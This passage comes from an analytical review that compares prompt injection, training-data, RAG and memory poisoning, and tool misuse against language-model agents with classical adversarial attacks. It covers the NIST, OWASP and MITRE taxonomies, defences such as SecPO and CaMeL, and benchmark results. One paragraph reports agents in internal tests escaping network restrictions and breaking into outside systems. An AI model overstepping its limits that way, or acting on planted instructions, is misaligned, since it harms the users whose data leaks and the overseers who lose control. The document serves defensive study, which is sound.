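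The same attack can therefore have a different name in each classification:

| Attack | NIST, 2025 | OWASP, language models, 2026 | OWASP, agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Own entry | 1: Prompt injection | 1: Agent goal hijack |
| Training data poisoning | Several entries, shared with predictive AI | 5: Data and model poisoning | No category of its own |
| RAG poisoning | No entry of its own | 9: Vector and embedding weaknesses | 6: Memory and context poisoning |
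| Memory poisoning | No entry of its own | Discussed under 1 | 6: Memory and context poisoning |
| Tool misuse | Section on agents | 3: Excessive agency | 2: Tool misuse |

OWASP's list for agents puts RAG stores, memories and context windows in one category, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. This makes sense for an agent that reads from all three. OWASP's list for language models gives RAG its own category and puts the lasting effect of an injection stored in memory under prompt injection, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

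Excessive agency means that an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. The category rose from sixth place to third in 2026. It describes a weakness in the application, whereas tool misuse is what an attacker does with that weakness. A help assistant that can delete customer accounts, but never needs to, has excessive agency even if nobody attacks it.

Students could easily misread OWASP's ranking. Prompt injection came first because security practitioners ranked it first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. The difference is visible in this edition because OWASP (2026) compared the practitioners' judgement with thousands of real incidents.

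OWASP says few successful injections reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely used injection. Records may also classify incidents by their consequences, so if an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a file, the person who reports it may call it a data leak. The list is a reasonable guide to what experts worry about, but its order doesn't measure how often each attack happens.

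### MITRE ATLAS and the strength of the evidence

ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the American non-profit MITRE. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, it breaks an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them).

ATLAS's entries are more specific than OWASP's categories. It divides prompt injection into direct and indirect versions and lists RAG poisoning as a separate technique. Zenity Labs defines RAG poisoning as planting content that may be false information or may contain instructions, so the ATLAS term covers two things that Zou and colleagues distinguish.

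MITRE lists memory poisoning under a separate technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which it defines as changing the context that an agent's model uses to influence the model's answers or actions over time. One version targets the stored memory, and the other targets earlier messages in the same conversation. The relevant technique for tools is *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which MITRE had earlier named after compromised plugins, the add-ons that connected early chatbots to other services.

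MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a feature that neither NIST's index nor OWASP's ranking offers, a label for the evidence behind each technique:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in research |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident |

This would help a student who reads about the 250-document experiment and EchoLeak in the same week. The experiment alone shows that a technique is feasible, since the researchers put the documents into their own training data. EchoLeak worked against a commercial product, but Microsoft knew of no affected customers, so on this evidence alone its technique would count as demonstrated. The label applies to a technique as a whole, so one real incident elsewhere would be enough to raise it.

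ATLAS also changes much faster than the NIST taxonomy. It grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The October version already included 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, developed with the security company Zenity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that new versions now come out monthly and that users can filter techniques by strength of evidence. They also describe planned software for practising defence, whose first scenarios include prompt injection against a company chatbot.

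Frequent updates help people defend a company but make a term of lectures harder to plan. A longer list of techniques also doesn't necessarily mean there are more kinds of attack, because an editor can split one entry into several.

*Updates* (2026) lists new AI-related techniques in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue. Security teams that don't use ATLAS will now find some of this material in the catalogue they already use.

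### How separate the teaching is

Lecturers on these courses often give attacks on language models their own sessions but seldom separate them from the older field of adversarial machine learning. Popa and Oprea both use image classifiers to introduce ideas that come up again with chatbots, and Jana's reading list starts with Szegedy and colleagues. George Mason's seminar adds two sessions on language models to a mostly classical programme. Chalmers and USC come closest to teaching a separate subject, since their course descriptions are almost entirely about generative models and agents.

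These seven courses at six universities are examples, not a survey. Five of the universities are American, and several of the courses are for students who already know machine learning. Universities whose security courses leave out AI don't appear here, so the average security student probably learns less about prompt injection than these examples suggest.

The classifications are not independent evidence either. Oprea helped write the taxonomy that both Northeastern courses use. The taxonomy's lead author, Vassilev, sat on the expert review board for OWASP's list for agents, and OWASP's 2026 list includes cross-references to NIST and ATLAS. A course and a taxonomy may therefore divide the subject the same way because the same people worked on both. A lecturer may also separate two topics just because each fills a session, whether or not the attacks differ in kind.

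Memory poisoning is the clearest example of teaching lagging behind the catalogues. Both ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents included it by the end of 2025, but in spring 2026 it appeared in neither Popa's slides nor George Mason's schedule.

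## How the cases compare with one another and with attacks on image classifiers

The table below compares the classical attack on image classifiers with the six language-model cases. In several rows, even the defence with the best evidence has had little testing.

| Case | Where the attack enters | Access it needs | Limit on the change | How long the effect lasts | How researchers judged success | Defence with the best evidence |
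|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | The picture | Usually the model's parameters | ε, often 8/255 per colour value | One picture | Wrong label | Adversarial training |
| Instructions in a web page | A page the assistant reads | A way to put text on that page | None | Up to a whole conversation, or longer if stored | Demonstrations, without rates | Training the model on strong injections |
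| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | An email, file, page or tool result | Control of that text, a view of the conversation and repeated tries | None | One turn, under the contest's rules | A program checked the action and a model checked its concealment | Model training plus checks on tool calls |
| 250 poisoned documents | Pretraining data | A way to get documents into the data | Number of documents | Until later training removes it, if it does | Rise in average perplexity | Scanning the finished model for triggers |
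| PoisonedRAG | Document collection | A way to add passages | Number of passages | Until someone deletes the passages | The attacker's answer appeared in the response | Answering from each passage separately |
| False memories | A document or page, then the assistant's memory | Control of that text | None | Until someone deletes the entry and its copies | Entry stored, recalled and acted on | A tuned warning in the system prompt, which failed on one model |
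| EchoLeak | An email | A way to email an employee | None | As long as Copilot can find the email | One demonstration on the real product | Limits on where data can go |

Research on attacks against image classifiers usually assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model. An attacker targeting a language model mainly needs a way to write something that the system will later read or learn from, and far more people have that kind of access. The effects also tend to last longer, since an altered picture misleads a classifier once, while a planted passage can mislead everyone who asks the same question until someone deletes it.

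### What counts as a successful attack

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those with classifiers. They warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress. They check six research areas for seven difficulties and find all seven only in poisoning. Prompt injection has six.

Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier. A wrong label is easy to score, but even people can find it hard to judge whether a jailbreak has produced harmful text. For example, someone without expert knowledge may not be able to tell whether a dangerous-looking set of instructions would work.

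Rando and colleagues count this as a difficulty for prompt injection too, though they also write that the goal of an injection is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly. The difficulty applies to only some of the cases here. An injected instruction often aims at one particular action, and a program can check whether the agent took it. Dziemian and colleagues used such a check in 39 of the Arena's 41 scenarios. When the harm lies in what the assistant tells the user, someone has to judge whether a false memory has biased a recommendation, or whether a summary has left out something important.

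Simple automatic checks can also make mistakes. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a new defence against prompt injection, used a test that counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the response. The researchers read 1,024 responses and found that the test had wrongly counted 67 of them, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is part of "indicate". When an attacker gets 800 tries at a task, one such mistake is enough for the task to count as a failure of the defence. The researchers therefore required nine verdicts from three language models to agree, and this stricter rule made no errors on the same responses.

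Different checks can also give different success rates for the same attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 agent tasks, reports an overall rate of 19.6% using a language model as the check and 15.4% using a simpler automatic check.

### Attacks without an ε

Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the attacker can change the picture, because the right label depends on what the picture shows. Replacing a cat with a dog would not show that the classifier had made a mistake. Rando and colleagues point out that a jailbreak has no such natural limit, since a model should never produce certain answers, whatever the input. An injected email has none either, because the attacker can write anything that fits in an email. Without a limit, it is hard to compare two defences and harder still to prove that one works.

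Two of the language-model cases, the 250-document experiment and PoisonedRAG, do have a limit, but it applies to the number of documents or passages, whatever they contain. RobustRAG's guarantee holds for a stated number of false passages among those retrieved. CaMeL limits what hostile texts can influence, regardless of their wording or number, since outside text can change the values in a plan but not its steps.

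A proof therefore needs some limit on the attacker, though not necessarily on the size of the change. The newer limits are in one way more realistic than ε, because a company can restrict who adds documents to its collection, but nobody can force an attacker to stay within 8/255.

### Searching for attacks and defences

The second part of the argument is that these problems are harder to solve, largely because automated search over text is worse than human attackers at finding attacks. A developer who can't find the strongest attacks can't train a model on them or test it with them.

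Automated attackers have since improved. GPT-Red did much better than the human testers in OpenAI's comparison. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks collected from human contests now rarely work on recent Gemini models, while a more capable automated attacker still succeeds. Better automated search makes today's defences less reliable, but it also gives developers stronger attacks to train on.

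Poisoning is hard to study mainly because the experiments are expensive. A rigorous test requires training a model from scratch, with and without the poison, which Rando and colleagues consider unaffordable for the leading models. The 250-document experiment supports their view, since its largest model had 13 billion parameters. They also warn that later training can overwrite earlier poisoning, which makes the lasting effect hard to predict. The conflicting results on whether backdoors survive clean training are consistent with that warning.

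Rando and colleagues see little hope for principled defences, because nobody can state formally what a safe answer is. The evidence so far supports their view for defences inside the model. RobustRAG and CaMeL avoid this problem by guaranteeing something narrower than a safe answer. RobustRAG can guarantee that one false passage will not change certain answers, and CaMeL is designed to stop a confidential file from being sent to a stranger.

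### One model, several scores

The third part of the argument, about evaluation, is easy to confirm. Developers often change commercial models and the software around them, so a later test may not measure the same system. In July 2026, an attacker on the Gray Swan benchmark had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic reports 4.8% for the same model in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had started testing its models with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

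In a coding test with 40 scenarios, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. An older model answered 57% of the requests in place of Opus 5 in the September test, which probably explains much of the increase. Anthropic had a good reason to include this substitution, since its customers get it too. But a reader who compared the two numbers might conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

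A low attack success rate can also have nothing to do with security. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 3.2% on *INFUSE*, but many of its runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit. RobustBench avoids most of these problems for image classifiers because anyone can download the models and repeat the test.

### The view that this is the same problem

Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections instances of the "exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one by Rando and colleagues, and the two positions are less opposed than they sound, because an old problem can take a form that is harder to study.

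If this view is right, adversarial training should follow the same pattern for text as for images. Training image classifiers on a fixed set of weak attacks failed to protect them, while training them on attacks optimised during training gave real but incomplete protection.

The first half of the prediction has come true. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which train on simple fixed injections, both failed against adaptive attackers. SecPO is a good test of the second half. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on injections that other language models wrote and improved during training. For each example, they kept the best of 240 tries. This took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors. They reused the finished injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

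They also changed SecAlign's training objective. In that objective, the ratios r_w and r_l compare the model with a frozen, undefended copy that reads the same injected text. Because the copy is easy to hijack, the comparison keeps the trained model closer to insecure behaviour. In SecPO, the copy reads the text without the injection:

r_w = p(y_w | text with injection) / p₀(y_w | text without injection)

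Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. The ratio r_l for the attacker's answer changes in the same way. The copy now shows how a model would behave if it ignored every injection.

The next table gives results for the larger model on 80 AgentDojo cases, with 800 attempts at each.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Cases in which an attack succeeded |
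|---|---|
| No defence | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% |
| SecPO with adversarial training | 8.8% |

Seven of the 80 cases still failed, so the protection is real but incomplete, as predicted. Two other findings fit the comparison with images less well. First, the larger model learned from a fixed set of attacks made for a different model, yet did about as well as the small one on a shared test. The strength of the training attacks may therefore matter more than whether the search for them continues throughout training. Second, the defence did not clearly reduce ordinary performance. The larger model's average score on six ordinary benchmarks was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after, while robust image classifiers lose several points of accuracy, possibly because ignoring instructions in clearly labelled data seldom conflicts with a language model's ordinary work.

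SecPO's developers ran these tests themselves. Outsiders have broken many defences that did well in their developers' own tests, so 8.8% may well be too low.

Nasr and colleagues qualify their comparison in their conclusion, writing that testing these defences "has more in common with the field of computer security" than with research on adversarial images, because experts write attacks by hand for each target. So although they see one continuous problem, they think researchers must change how they test.

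### The view that this is ordinary software security

Other researchers think the main fault is giving authority to a component that nobody can trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, proposes treating the model as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Software outside the model would check every action against an explicit policy, which would have to adapt to the task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who falls for a phishing email. An agent's protections should hold when its model has been fooled, just as an operating system should stay secure when its user has been. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that most research on agents comes from an AI perspective and neglects decades of work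 on computer security.

The position paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Controls outside the model should do better, because they don't depend on recognising an attack. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) similarly contrasts systems that offer a guarantee with defences, such as detectors, that do well on fixed tests but fail against adaptive attacks.

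The results on tool misuse support this view. CaMeL can block a leak even when an injection has completely fooled the model that reads the email. SecPO's remaining failures fit the conjecture too, although no experiment can show that attackers will always succeed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all broke an established rule about where information may flow. In one, hostile text from a document or website got into ChatGPT's memory, and the Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. Ordinary controls on what outside text may write to memory and on which servers the app may contact could have helped. However, this argument relies on hindsight, and it is easier to name the rule that would have stopped a known attack than to write rules that stop the next one and still let the agent work.

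The position paper acknowledges that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" has to become something that software can check, and that what counts as "sensitive" depends on the situation. It also acknowledges that tracking information with labels becomes less useful once a model has read it. If a model reads an email, a contract and a stored memory, the safe assumption is that its output depends on all three. After a few steps, nearly everything carries every label, and a strict policy may block most of the agent's work.

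Controls outside the model can also fail. In one incident discussed in the position paper, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions through a shared service and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Some of the models' safeguards were off, and no outside attacker was directing the agents. The position paper attributes the failure to how these particular controls were built, arguing that they did not check every route out. That explanation is convincing, but it also means that ordinary software security has many failures of its own.

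This view is least useful when an assistant only gives a wrong answer. If PoisonedRAG makes a help assistant state the wrong refund deadline, the assistant has broken no access rule and sent nothing to a stranger.

Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not solve the whole security problem. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) observes that after parameterised queries solved SQL injection, websites still had to control who could log in and what each user could do. Similarly, agents that pass work to one another need rules about whose permissions apply, even if nobody is attacking them.

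### The view that the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues also discuss a more optimistic reading of the same facts. On this reading, small changes to pictures were a toy problem that researchers chose because they could define it, and attacks on language models look like a harder problem because researchers have moved on to real security. Newer models are also more difficult to attack than older ones. If this is right, attack success rates should keep falling as developers improve their models and add safeguards.

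On the July version of the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor. In the September browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 110 scenarios with auto mode on. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

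The trend is not uniform. On *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, which is much smaller and the least capable of the three.

"Impossible" may also be too strong a word. One reader of the Schneier post objected that the paper cited to support the claim is about jailbreaks, and that a different model design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was more careful, saying in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

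### Average-case and worst-case security

Rando and colleagues reply to the optimists that most of the progress concerns the average case. Suppose s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds against a model, and P(a) is the chance that an attacker uses it. Then

average case = sum over all a of P(a) × s(a)

worst case = the largest s(a)

A defence that stops the thousand most common attacks greatly lowers the average attack success rate, but the worst-case rate remains 100% if one unusual attack still works every time.

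Robust accuracy on image classifiers is the share of pictures for which no permitted change leads to a wrong label, so it measures the worst case for each picture. Testing an agent on a fixed list of injections measures only the average result over that list. The closest worst-case equivalent for an agent is the share of scenarios in which a strong attacker, given many attempts, succeeds at least once.

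Anthropic's September system card reports both kinds of result for Opus 5. The first row covers coding, tool use and computer use, and the other three rows cover 40 coding scenarios. Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker.

| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Older version of Shade, 200 attempts | 2.68% | 68% (27 of 40) |
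| Stronger version of Shade, 200 attempts | 90.93% | 100% (40 of 40) |
| Stronger version of Shade, with probes | 18.21% | 100% (40 of 40) |

Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate per attempt rose from under 3% to over 90%. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that favors the attacker far more than real conditions do. Even so, the increase means that the low rates in the first two rows are partly due to weak attackers.

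The probes cut successful attempts by four-fifths but did not fully protect any scenario. They are still worth having because an attacker who needs several tries is more likely to be noticed, and many attackers will never have anything as strong as the new version of Shade.

The two measures can rank models differently. Sonnet 5 failed more often than Opus 5 on the July benchmark of fixed attacks, but the stronger Shade succeeded in only 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking on. Part of this difference may arise because Opus 5 passed some requests to an older model, while Sonnet 5 did not do so in the earlier coding test.

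How much the worst case matters depends on the attacker's opportunities. Someone who leaves a hostile comment on a public web page, hoping an agent will read it, faces roughly the average case. Someone who wants one company's files can buy the same assistant and practise on it in private, much as Aim spent three months studying Copilot, before sending a single email. Someone who poisons pretraining data is in a weaker position because they must place the documents before the model exists and can't adjust them afterwards.

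### Where the dispute over a separate branch stands

Attacks on language models are hard to treat as one branch because some have much more in common with earlier research than others. Training data poisoning is the closest to it. *BadNets* had already described a hidden trigger that accuracy tests miss, and the 250-document experiment mainly added the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Research on prompt injection uses adaptive testing and adversarial training from work on images, but it lacks a reliable gradient search and an equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker can change an image.

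EchoLeak belongs mostly to software security, because developers can block the route the data took without using machine learning. An image classifier has no mailbox or files to leak, so researchers studying altered images never had to consider whose instructions a model was following.

PoisonedRAG and many false memories do not fit well into work on either classifier robustness or program security, because a false statement contains no instruction that the model should ignore and breaks no access rule. The most promising defences check how many independent sources agree and who wrote each one, which is closer to fact-checking than to either tradition. Neither Rando and colleagues' six research areas nor NIST's index of attacks has a separate category for these cases.
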